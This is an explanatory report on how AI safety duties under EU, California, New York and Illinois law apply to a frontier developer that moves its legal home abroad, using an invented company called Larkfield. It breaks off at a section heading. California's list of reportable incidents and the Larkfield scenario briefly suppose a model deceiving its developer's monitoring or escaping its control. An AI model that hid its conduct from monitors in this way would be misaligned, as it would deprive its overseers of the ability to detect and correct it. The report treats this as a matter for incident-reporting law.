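# Jurisdiction and enforceability of AI safety obligations after a company moves its legal home

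## What a company moves, and what safety law asks of it

Redomiciling means moving a company's legal home, or domicile, to another state or country. The domicile is where the company is registered, and the law of that place governs its internal affairs, including how shareholders vote, what duties directors owe them, and how the company prepares and audits its accounts. Companies have long changed domicile, mostly for tax reasons, access to finance or a simpler group structure. The practice now matters to AI safety because California, New York and the European Union have imposed safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers may have to publish how they manage dangerous capabilities, let outsiders test their models, or report serious incidents to an authority within days. If a developer then moves its legal home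 abroad, regulators may lose, keep or gain the power to enforce those duties against it.

A move involves up to three kinds of place. The origin state is the one the company leaves, and the new home state is the one whose law governs it afterwards. A market state is any place where the company has users or customers, wherever its legal home is. One country can be both origin and market state. For example, if a US company moves to Singapore and Americans keep using its products, the United States is both.

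### Changing the legal home

The UK government's *Initial assessment of the proposed framework for a UK corporate re-domiciliation regime* (2026) describes domicile as the place where a company chooses to be governed. A company can operate, sell, have its headquarters and pay tax elsewhere, and it can change its domicile without relocating any employees.

A company can move its legal home by conversion, merger or transfer of assets. In a conversion, the company leaves one country's register and joins another's while remaining the same legal person. *Transferring a foreign entity's registration (re-domiciliation)*, a guide from Singapore's company registry, ACRA, describes this as a transfer of legal registration. Both countries must allow it. According to UK officials, the United States, Canada and Switzerland let companies leave this way, while Singapore and Hong Kong only accept arrivals.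 Hong Kong's scheme opened on 23 May 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In a merger, the company combines with an existing company in the destination country, and the existing company carries on the business. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) lists merging and setting up new entities as the ways to migrate a business under UK law, which has no conversion procedure. A transfer of assets typically means forming a new company, redrawing the old one's contracts, handing over its assets and winding it up, according to the UK government's consultation paper *Open for business* (2026). The choice of route affects which duties carry over under company law.

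Few companies move their legal home. The UK government knew of 12 parent companies that had moved their domicile to the UK since 2006 and 29 that had moved out. Hong Kong, which has more than 1.5 million registered companies, recorded 30 conversions between May and December 2025. Cost deters some companies. One listed investment company in Jersey dropped the idea of moving to the UK by asset transfer after estimating the cost at about £2.5 million. But a law firm told UK officials that a parent company with enough reason to move will use whatever mechanism exists, and that the largest companies do not treat cost and complexity as barriers. A frontier developer is much more like those companies than like the Jersey fund, so cost alone is unlikely to stop it from moving.

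The officials list "a more favourable regulatory environment" among the usual motives for moving, but the phrase is broad. When Slaughter and May mention a lighter compliance burden as a reason to move to Hong Kong, they mean that a company already operating or listed there would no longer have to comply with both Hong Kong's rules and those of the place where it incorporated. Escaping a safety statute is a different aim, and a change of domicile does not obviously achieve it.

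### Four things that move separately

A company can move at least four things, each without moving the others.

Strictly speaking, redomiciling concerns only the legal entity. Large companies are groups in which a parent owns subsidiaries, some of which hold assets while others employ people and serve customers. The UK government expects most demand for conversion to come from holding companies in the middle of such groups, because a trading company may have to go to the trouble of moving its whole operation. An AI group can likewise move its parent and leave behind the subsidiary that employs the engineers.

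A group can transfer ownership of its intellectual property by contract. It assigns its patents, copyright in code and trade secrets to a company abroad, which licenses them back. This requires no change to the computers and may not noticeably affect the engineers' work.

In this report, stored data and records include training data, user logs and safety records. The safety records are test results, risk assessments, incident logs and the messages in which staff argued over them. A company can copy all of these to a server abroad and delete the copies at home. Staff at home may still be able to open the files on that server, and whether they can will matter a great deal in court. Model weights are the numbers learned in training, which make up a working model once there is software to run them. They are hard to classify because they are both a file and a valuable secret.

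A company's operations, meaning its staff, offices and computers, are slow to move. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, concludes that a developer would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property together to escape the US government's leverage. That would mean moving millions of chips and hundreds if not thousands of people. The essay also reports that AI companies have already used the prospect of relocating to bargain against regulation, so a possible move can affect safety law even if it never happens. A company can move its paperwork and files quickly, and these are what a safety regulator most often wants to see.

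### The power to make rules, to judge and to enforce

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into the powers to make rules, to judge and to enforce. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, publishes the standard American statement of these powers in its Restatement of foreign relations law. Courts often follow this summary, although it does not bind them. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, quotes the Restatement's current definitions. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, in particular through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to use the state's power to compel compliance.

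A speeding tourist shows how they come apart. A Canadian rents a car in Italy and drives too fast.

- **Making rules:** the Italian speed limit binds her although she is not Italian.
- **Judging:** an Italian court can hear the case and fine her, and may be able to do so after she has flown home.
- **Enforcing:** Italian police can stop her at the roadside, but they cannot go to Toronto and collect the money unless Canada helps.

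The power to make rules reaches furthest, because it needs only a link between the state and what it regulates. Meessen (1988), in *Conflicts of Jurisdiction Under the New Restatement*, lists the links recognised by the Restatement of that time: conduct within the territory, conduct elsewhere that has or is meant to have substantial effects there, the activities of the state's own nationals anywhere, and certain foreign conduct against its security. A company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated, so redomiciling ends the nationality link. The links of territory and effect remain as long as the company has staff or users in the country. The law is less settled on how weak those links can become. The current Restatement requires a "genuine connection", but Ryngaert regrets that it does not give more guidance on what makes a territorial link genuine. He doubts that merely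 clearing a dollar payment through an American bank would be enough.

Meessen, a German professor who advised on the earlier text, thought the threefold division was too coarse. A state may have a law that clearly applies and a defendant who is clearly before its courts, and still lack the power to take evidence abroad. It must then rely on the evidence at home or ask the foreign government for help. He wanted lawyers to examine each such power separately instead of treating them all as "enforcement". His objection has some force for AI safety, because a regulator usually wants information first, and the rules on getting information from abroad differ from those on collecting a fine.

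### Disclosure, audit and incident reporting

Frontier AI laws differ in many details, but three duties recur. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study covering developments up to June 2026, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. All nine call for a published safety framework, and many add incident reporting. Legislators have fought most over the third duty, outside evaluation.

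**Disclosure** duties require a company to produce documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models.

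A developer may redact the public versions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it keeps the unredacted information for five years. Other laws require longer retention. CSIS gives the general pattern as the life of the model plus five years, and the EU's period as ten years. A company can publish a web page from anywhere, but a regulator who doubted the page would want to read the unredacted text, which is among the records that a company can send abroad.

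**An audit or evaluation** by an outside tester requires access to query the model, perhaps with its safeguards switched off. The tester may also want to inspect the weights, premises or logs, or question the people who did the training. Few lawmakers have made outside testing compulsory. California requires a large developer only to disclose how far it involved third-party evaluators. New York's legislators included a mandate in the first draft of their RAISE Act but removed it, while Illinois kept one in its recently approved S.B. 315. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but lets them do it themselves. The act's voluntary Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators, except where the model resembles one already accepted as safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. This is the hardest of the three duties to perform at a distance, because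 it requires continued cooperation from someone at the company, not just a finished document.

**Incident reporting** needs a timely message. The California Legislature gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The list of such incidents is short:

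- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Incident-reporting deadlines vary elsewhere. According to CSIS, New York's is 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger. The European code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

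The report can be brief. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer's internal use of the model was involved. A developer can easily send it from abroad, but an authority that never hears of an incident does not know that a deadline has passed. California partly addresses this by barring developers from gagging certain employees or punishing them for telling the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger of this kind. This protection depends on whether any employees are in a position to know, and on where they work.

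### A hypothetical developer

Larkfield, an invented company, is a Delaware corporation that its executives run from San Francisco. It trains frontier models and has users in California, the EU and Australia. It earns more than $500 million a year, which makes it a "large" developer in California. Its board decides to move the parent company, the intellectual property and the safety records to another country. The engineers stay where they are, as employees of a Californian subsidiary.

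| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company | Delaware | New home state |
| Owner of the intellectual property | Parent in Delaware | Parent in the new home state |
| Safety records | Servers in California | Servers in the new home state |
| Engineers and offices | San Francisco | San Francisco |
| Users | California, the EU, Australia | California, the EU, Australia |

Suppose that a month later an engineer in San Francisco finds that a model has been deceiving the company's monitoring in the way California's list describes. The logs that prove it belong to the foreign parent and are stored on a server abroad, though she can still open them from her desk. California has a rule, a deadline and a witness within its borders, but no power to enter the building where the server is. Authorities in Brussels and Canberra have users to protect but no Larkfield engineer in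 their territory to question.

### Three views, and where they part

One view is that a developer must meet the safety duties of any territory where it serves users, wherever its legal home is, so moving changes little. Another is that moving weakens the regulator, because duties are harder to enforce once the documents, decision-makers and money are in a country whose authorities need not help. A third, which Redwood Research defends for the United States, is that the country a company is leaving can stop the move, using export controls and the president's existing emergency powers over financial transactions.

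Part of the disagreement is about what a duty attaches to. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish rules triggered by how someone uses AI, by a property of the model (such as the computing power used to train it), and by a property of the company (such as spending more than a set amount a year on AI research). They favour the last kind. A rule about use in California still applies to use there after the company moves, whereas a rule about the company raises the question of whether, after a merger or a transfer of assets, the company that owed the duty is still the one doing the work.

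The views also differ on whether a regulator can obtain Larkfield's records, test its model and receive its incident reports when the parent company is abroad but the engineers are not. If Larkfield refuses, the regulator may have a fine it cannot collect, or it may have to turn to market exclusion, an order that keeps a product from users in its territory and so disadvantages them too. Redwood Research considered the origin state's powers over a complete departure, chips and staff included, but Larkfield moves neither. It is therefore unclear how many of those powers would apply to a transfer of shares, contracts and files, and whether any would still work once the company had gone. Larkfield can also send a copy of the weights abroad and keep running the original in California, which complicates all of these questions.

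## The view that duties follow the market

Some people think that moving a company's legal home changes little, because the company usually wants to keep its customers. They argue that modern safety laws attach to selling or deploying a model in a territory, so a developer that still serves users there still owes the duties. Product law has long worked this way. A toy maker in Vietnam that sells toys in Lyon has to meet the EU's safety limits, wherever its registered office is. On this view, Larkfield's parent company would still owe duties in California and the EU after leaving Delaware, because it would still have users there.

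The European Commission officially takes this position. Its *Scope and objectives*, an explanation of the AI Act, describes the law as applying to public and private actors "inside and outside the EU" who put a model or system on the EU market. In California, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, holds the same view. In 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Wiener was defending, would drive companies out of the state. Wiener replied that the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so a company could not escape it by leaving. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 became law a year later.

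Whether Wiener's reply also applies to current laws depends on their wording. A legislature can attach a duty to where a company is incorporated, where it trains its models, where it deploys them, its revenue, or the computing power used to train a model. A move affects only some of these.

### The four scope clauses

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether the provider is based inside the Union or "in a third country". A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. Placing on the market means making the model available in the Union for the first time. The place of incorporation does not matter, so Larkfield, which was a foreign provider when its parent was in Delaware, will remain one in its new home state. Because the definition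 includes those who have a model developed, a parent abroad still counts as the provider if its Californian subsidiary does the training.

A further clause in Article 2 covers providers and deployers outside the Union when the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". This clause concerns AI systems, while the act's heaviest duties for frontier developers concern general-purpose AI models. Suppose a recruiter in Singapore uses a Larkfield model to rank applicants for a bank in Paris. The clause covers the recruiter's system but does not obviously cover Larkfield's model. Whether the frontier duties apply therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model is placed on the Union market.

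Those duties fall on models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can designate other models using criteria such as the number of users, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Moving the parent company changes neither the amount of computation used in training nor the number of users.

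California's law contains no territorial limit. The California Legislature defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer includes the revenue of every company under common control, so Larkfield cannot fall below it by booking sales through a sister company abroad.

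A California court would probably not apply SB 53 to a laboratory in Seoul with no Californian staff or customers, even though the statute's literal wording covers it. California courts presume that a state statute does not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature shows that it should. But Larkfield has engineers, offices and users in California, so any sensible reading would probably cover it.

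New York's legislators copied most of California's definitions and added a territorial limit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as its sponsor introduced it, confines the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so any one of the three is enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers that make their models available in New York, but the clause would also cover a developer with a research team in Brooklyn and no customers in the state, because it would be developing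 its model partly in New York.

Larkfield has no users or staff in New York, so the RAISE Act does not cover it before or after the move. If it opened its service to New Yorkers, the act would apply whether the parent was in Delaware or abroad.

The same bill bars a large developer from operating in New York without a current disclosure statement, which lists its names, offices, main owners and contacts. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. If Larkfield had been serving New Yorkers and then moved by transferring its assets to a new company, the move would have required a new filing. A conversion might also require one, depending on which details changed.

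Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The registration rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is much like New York's and covers only large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". The duties to publish a framework, report incidents and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year apply to any large frontier developer, without that geographic limit.

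Lawyers could read this difference in two ways. Since the legislators limited registration to activity in Illinois but did not limit the audit, perhaps they meant the audit to reach further. Or they may have assumed that only registered developers would owe the other duties. The second reading is easier to defend in court, because every company Illinois regulates would then have a link to the state. The definitions of a frontier developer also differ slightly in tense. In Illinois it is someone who "trains" a frontier model, while in California and New York it is someone who "has trained" one. This could matter if a new company takes over a finished model and trains nothing itself.

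| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does place of incorporation matter? | No | No | No | No |
| Does place of training matter? | No | Not in the text | Yes: training partly in New York is enough | For registration only |
| Does deployment matter? | Yes: the model must be on the EU market | For the transparency report only | Yes: deployment partly in New York is enough | For registration and the transparency report |
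| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties |
| Computing power | 10²⁵ operations (presumption of systemic risk) | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Larkfield before the move | Within the act | Within the act | Outside, unless it serves New York | Outside the registration rule; within the other duties only if read literally |
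| Larkfield after the move | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The last row is the best evidence for the view. Larkfield has changed its parent company's nationality, the owner of its intellectual property and the location of its records, but its duties on paper are unchanged.

### Triggers by company, by model and by market

The table mixes several kinds of trigger, and some would no longer apply if a company moved more thoroughly than Larkfield did. Ball and Ramakrishnan's distinction between rules about use, models and companies helps separate these triggers if we substitute the market for use.

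A company trigger is a fact about the developer, such as its place of incorporation or its revenue. Redomiciling would immediately defeat a trigger based on place of incorporation, which is presumably why none of the four legislatures relied on one. Revenue is much harder to escape. The three American states count the whole group's revenue, so the developer would have to leave the group, for example through a sale to an unrelated buyer. Triggers that depend on the developer's identity may also be weak if the company that trained the model no longer runs it. New York's original law addressed some manoeuvres of this kind by letting regulators look behind a corporate structure set up in bad faith, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. The amending bill contains no such provision.

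A model trigger depends on a fact about the model, such as the computing power used to train it, which doesn't change when the company moves. A developer can avoid the threshold by training differently, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to mimic a larger one, is an obvious way to do it. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models and the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But a developer can distil a model just as easily without moving, so this weakness in the threshold has little to do with relocation.

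A market trigger depends on where the model is available, so a developer must withdraw from the market to avoid it; redomiciling is not enough. New York's word "developed" adds a trigger based on where the work is done, which a developer can avoid only by moving its engineers and probably its computers too.

A developer could move anywhere and still fit the definition in a law with no territorial words, but such a law does not specify what links the company to the state. A court has to find that link in the facts, and each thing the company moves out of the state leaves fewer facts to choose from. New York's clause is narrower on paper, but it applies only where the company already has a link to the state.

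The market view also depends on regulators being able to reach the company that owes the duties. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the RAISE Act to mean that a company that only licenses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. On that reading, if Larkfield sold to New Yorkers through an independent reseller in Manhattan, the duties would stay with Larkfield abroad and the reseller would owe none. The EU AI Act goes further by also covering importers and distributors of AI systems and the authorised representatives of providers based outside the Union.

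### Internal, unreleased and withdrawn models

The view is weakest when there is no sale to attach a duty to. A developer's staff may use its most capable model for months before any customer sees it, and some of the harms these laws address, such as a model evading its developer's control, can occur without a customer.

It is disputed whether the EU AI Act covers a model that Larkfield uses only internally, to write code and run experiments in San Francisco. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, treats internal deployment as something that can make the act apply, but it also sets out the argument against this for general-purpose models. Article 2 covers AI systems placed on the market or put into service, and "putting into service" includes a provider's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. A developer that keeps such a model to itself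 could therefore argue that the act does not apply.

Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act, complicates that argument. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". It also treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into one of its own systems and puts that system into service. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so Recital 97 helps a regulator but does not settle the question.

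Even on the generous reading, the act may not cover Larkfield's internal use of its model. The act defines putting into service as supply to a deployer for first use, or for own use, "in the Union", and Larkfield's engineers use the model in California. Unless the output reaches Europe, perhaps as code in a product sold there, it is hard to see what brings this use under the act.

The American states dealt with internal use more directly. New York and Illinois both adopted California's requirement for regular summaries of the risks of such use. But New York's scope clause limits the law to models developed, deployed or operating in the state. Suppose Larkfield sells one model to New Yorkers and keeps a more capable one for its staff in San Francisco. The New York law does not appear to cover the second model, even though Larkfield does business in the state. California's law covers both models,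 since its duties follow the developer and the work happens in California anyway.

A model that has been built but not released raises a similar problem. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service, though this exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. Apollo Research reads the exclusion as covering all of training, including the later stages that improve the base model. A separate exclusion covers models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

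California's law covers a developer as soon as it begins a large enough training run. The developer's framework must explain how it secures the weights of unreleased models, and it must report critical safety incidents involving any of its frontier models. The transparency report is not due until the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Releasing it to a few chosen customers would count, unless the main purpose was to have them help develop or evaluate the model.

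Finally, a developer can leave a market. If Larkfield stops offering new models in the EU, it no longer places them on the market there, so the main clause of Article 2 does not cover them. Defenders of the view can reply that few developers would give up so many customers to avoid some paperwork and testing. This reply is reasonable for the EU and perhaps for California, but weaker for a small state. It also depends on companies wanting to stay, which could change if the duties became more expensive or a model became more valuable for internal use than for sale.

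Duties that depend on market presence can also end when a company withdraws, even if its model still poses a danger there. A model that nobody in France can buy could still help someone attack a French hospital's computers. International law may allow a state to regulate conduct abroad because of its effects at home, as the Restatement recognises, but none of the four legislatures made harm within its territory the general test for who owes these duties.

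### What the US Constitution allows a state to do

An American state that regulates a developer abroad or in another state must account for the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce. Courts have long inferred from the clause a limit on state regulation, known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Most of the farms were in other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect dictating how people in Iowa should keep their animals. All nine justices rejected an almost automatic ban on state laws with practical effects elsewhere, and the majority treated the doctrine as mainly a bar on discrimination against outsiders. The justices disagreed about how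 far judges may weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, so a very burdensome law that treats everyone alike could still be struck down.

The ruling supports the market view. If California can set conditions on pork sold in its shops, New York has a strong argument that it can set conditions on models deployed to New Yorkers, even if all the training takes place elsewhere. MultiState suggests that New York's scope clause could help the RAISE Act survive a challenge of this kind, and notes that California's law has no such clause. SB 53 differs from the pork law because its duties do not depend on a sale. The Supreme Court distinguished the pork law from one that directly regulated transactions wholly outside a state by people with no connection to it. The imagined laboratory in Seoul could rely on that distinction, but Larkfield could not, at least while its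 engineers remain in San Francisco.

A move abroad might still give Larkfield one argument that it could not make with a Delaware parent. The Supreme Court has sometimes been stricter with state laws that burden foreign commerce, because the country may need to speak with one voice with other nations. That argument would be hard to win against a rule that treats foreign and American developers alike.

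### Federal challenges to the state laws

The federal government poses the more immediate threat to the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the situation at the end of November 2026. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation displaces state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

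None of these measures is a statute, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but they can still put pressure on a state. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and the state replaced it with a weaker, notice-based law before any court had ruled. The lawsuits therefore did not establish how far a state may go in regulating AI.

California has had some success in court defending a different statute, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A federal district court refused xAI's request to block it, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The outcome may affect how judges treat other laws that require disclosure by developers, but the case does not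 test SB 53.

Congress could settle the question. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June 2026 two House members, one from each party, published a draft that would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These are almost exactly the duties at issue here, though it is arguable whether the word "new" exempts laws already in force. On 19 November Trahan proposed that federal law should instead set a minimum, leaving more protective state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast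 expects the bill to move in that direction once Democrats control the House in January 2027.

The California Legislature wrote SB 53 to give way wherever federal law overrides it, and the Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. For Larkfield, a strong federal statute would make the whole United States the market state, and the dormant Commerce Clause would no longer be an obstacle because it restrains the states, not Congress. If a federal statute instead overrode the state laws and replaced them with few duties, the EU AI Act would be the only one of the four that still bound the company to a significant degree, and it probably does not cover the model Larkfield keeps for its own engineers.

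## The view that moving weakens the regulator

Larkfield's duties look the same on paper before and after its move. People who think moving weakens regulators can accept this and still doubt that California officials could enforce those duties against a parent company abroad.

A move, or the expectation of one, could also change what officials attempt. An agency with a small staff will probably pursue the cases it can win, and a case against a foreign parent is likely to be slower and more expensive than one against a local company. Legislators who expect developers to leave may write a weaker law or none at all, in which case the developers get what they want without moving.

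Some people would welcome the pressure that a company's ability to move puts on regulators. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?*, an opinion piece from July 2025, compares governments to hamburger chains, arguing that McDonald's serves its customers better because there is a Burger King across the street. By the same argument, a country that regulates AI badly should lose its developers, and the fear of losing them should make it regulate better.

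Others want protection from a government they distrust. In June 2026, after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its most advanced models, a columnist in the political magazine CounterPunch called the order unconstitutional. He urged AI companies to move their legal homes and operations out of the country. He wrote that they should look for a government that would promise not to interfere in return for investment and a reasonable tax rate.

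The hamburger comparison is weak for safety because the people harmed may not be the ones who made the choice. Someone who buys a bad hamburger can go elsewhere next time. But if a country attracts a developer with light safety oversight, it gets the jobs and taxes, while an accident could harm people in countries that had no say in the decision.

### A game between a government and a company

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), describe the conflict as a game with three moves:

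1. The government decides whether to regulate. It usually starts with conduct inside its borders, where it has police, staff and information.
2. The company complies, evades or leaves the market. Evading means moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while still hoping to serve customers in the first place.
3. If the company evades, the government either tolerates it or extends its law to conduct abroad.

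Evasion is hard for a company that sells bulky goods such as cars, because customs officers can seize them at the port. It is much easier for a company that sells something over the internet. For instance, online casinos have long taken bets from countries where gambling is illegal.

Lancieri and colleagues put no numbers on the payoffs, but their reasoning can be written as a simple comparison. Let V be the yearly profit from a market before any compliance costs, C the yearly cost of complying, M the yearly cost of evading from abroad, and p the chance that the government responds by shutting the company out. Complying is worth V − C, evading is worth (1 − p)V − M, and leaving is worth nothing. Evading therefore beats complying only when

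C > M + pV.

Suppose Larkfield makes $200 million a year in the EU, and complying would cost $15 million while evading would cost $5 million. Evasion pays only if the chance of losing the market is below 5%. If complying cost $100 million, evasion would pay at any chance below 47.5%. A valuable market is a strong deterrent only if the company thinks it might lose that market.

This also shows how a move could weaken a regulator whose law still applies. Moving the safety records abroad makes a violation harder to prove, which lowers p. Subsidies from a foreign government lower M. And if Larkfield keeps the model for its own engineers, it has no sales of the model to lose, so the threat of exclusion works only if the regulator can exclude Larkfield's other products.

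The game can end in four ways within a single country:

| Outcome | When it happens |
|---|---|
| No regulation | The government thinks the technology harmless, or thinks that policing evasion would cost more than it is worth |
| Compliance | Evading is too expensive, or companies expect the government to extend its law and defeat them |
| Some companies comply and others evade | Some companies can evade cheaply, and the government cannot stop all of them |
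| Withdrawal | Complying costs more than the market is worth, and evading is too expensive or likely to fail |

Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion "relatively rare", even among companies that sell digital products, partly because companies know that governments can make the third move. The EU made that move at the outset by covering foreign providers in the AI Act.

Extending a law abroad still leaves gaps. Google scanned millions of books in the United States, where it could rely on the defence of fair use. Europeans could search the results, even though the copying might have broken European copyright law had it taken place in Europe. AI developers may be able to do something similar. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is an open question whether that law covers training done outside the EU.

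The Google example suggests that a company can more easily escape a rule about how it makes something than a rule about what it sells. Safety duties are hard to classify as either. A regulator may be able to require test results from anyone who sells a model in its territory, but the testing, and any carelessness in it, happens wherever the developer works.

One example cited for the third move is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires US-based companies to produce data wherever they store it. Congress passed it after an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The act works well when a company moves its servers abroad, but less obviously when it moves its legal home.

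### When governments compete for companies

In the second version of the game, companies can influence the laws of the countries they move to by sharing the gains from evasion with them, through jobs, taxes and exports. Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland as an example. It attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and as more came, it had more reason to please them, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. The CounterPunch columnist recommended much the same bargain, though he saw it as a way to escape oppression.

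For Larkfield, the new home state's incentives may matter more than its statutes. A country that has just attracted a frontier developer has little reason to help California question the company's directors. It might refuse even if its own safety law were strict, because cooperating could deter other developers from moving there.

Competition between governments doesn't have to end in weak rules. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results, which depend on how much governments disagree and how much companies save by selling one product everywhere:

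- **Separate local rules:** countries tolerate modest differences, as they do in consumer protection.
- **Harmonisation:** countries agree on similar rules because the differences cost too much, as happened to some extent in competition law.
- **One country's rules spread:** companies follow a large market's strict rule everywhere because it is cheaper than making two versions. Apple did this with USB-C charging ports after the EU required them. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect.
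- **Fragmentation:** each country insists on its own rules whatever the cost, and some companies leave.

They expect fragmentation for AI, with occasional cooperation among friendly countries, because governments treat the technology as a matter of national security. They also see a risk that companies will play governments off against each other in a race to the bottom. Fragmentation is bad for a regulator whose developer has left, because the regulator would need help from abroad. The regulator would do much better if Larkfield had moved to a country inside one of the friendly groups.

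### Flags of convenience

Human Progress compares AI havens to flags of convenience, under which owners register merchant ships in another country, usually for lighter regulation, lower taxes or looser labour laws. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong account for more than half of the world's shipping capacity. The American share fell from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%, and Human Progress asks whether the same could happen to AI if the US government required licences. The figures show that registrations can move almost completely, but not how much of the fall was due to safety rules rather than wages, taxes or the growth of other countries' fleets.

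The comparison fits in some ways. A shipowner can change a ship's flag without changing its route, crew or engine, much as Larkfield changes its parent company without moving its engineers. The country that registers the ship collects the fees, but an oil spill would probably reach another country's coast.

But an AI developer has less freedom from other governments than a shipowner does. A ship on the high seas is generally subject only to the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies. Larkfield's computers and users are always in some country, so another government nearly always has a claim to regulate the company.

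In one respect, the view that moving weakens the regulator has more force for AI than for shipping. Foreign ships have to come into port, where local inspectors can board them and detain an unsafe one. Larkfield's model reaches Brussels only as answers sent over the internet. An official there can test the answers and perhaps block the service, but has nothing physical to inspect because the weights and test records are somewhere else.

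Human Progress names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as havens, mostly because of their taxes and support for start-ups. Estonia is an odd choice for anyone trying to avoid safety regulation, because it belongs to the EU. A frontier developer that moved there would bring its directors and records within reach of the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

### Moves for investors and shareholder lawsuits

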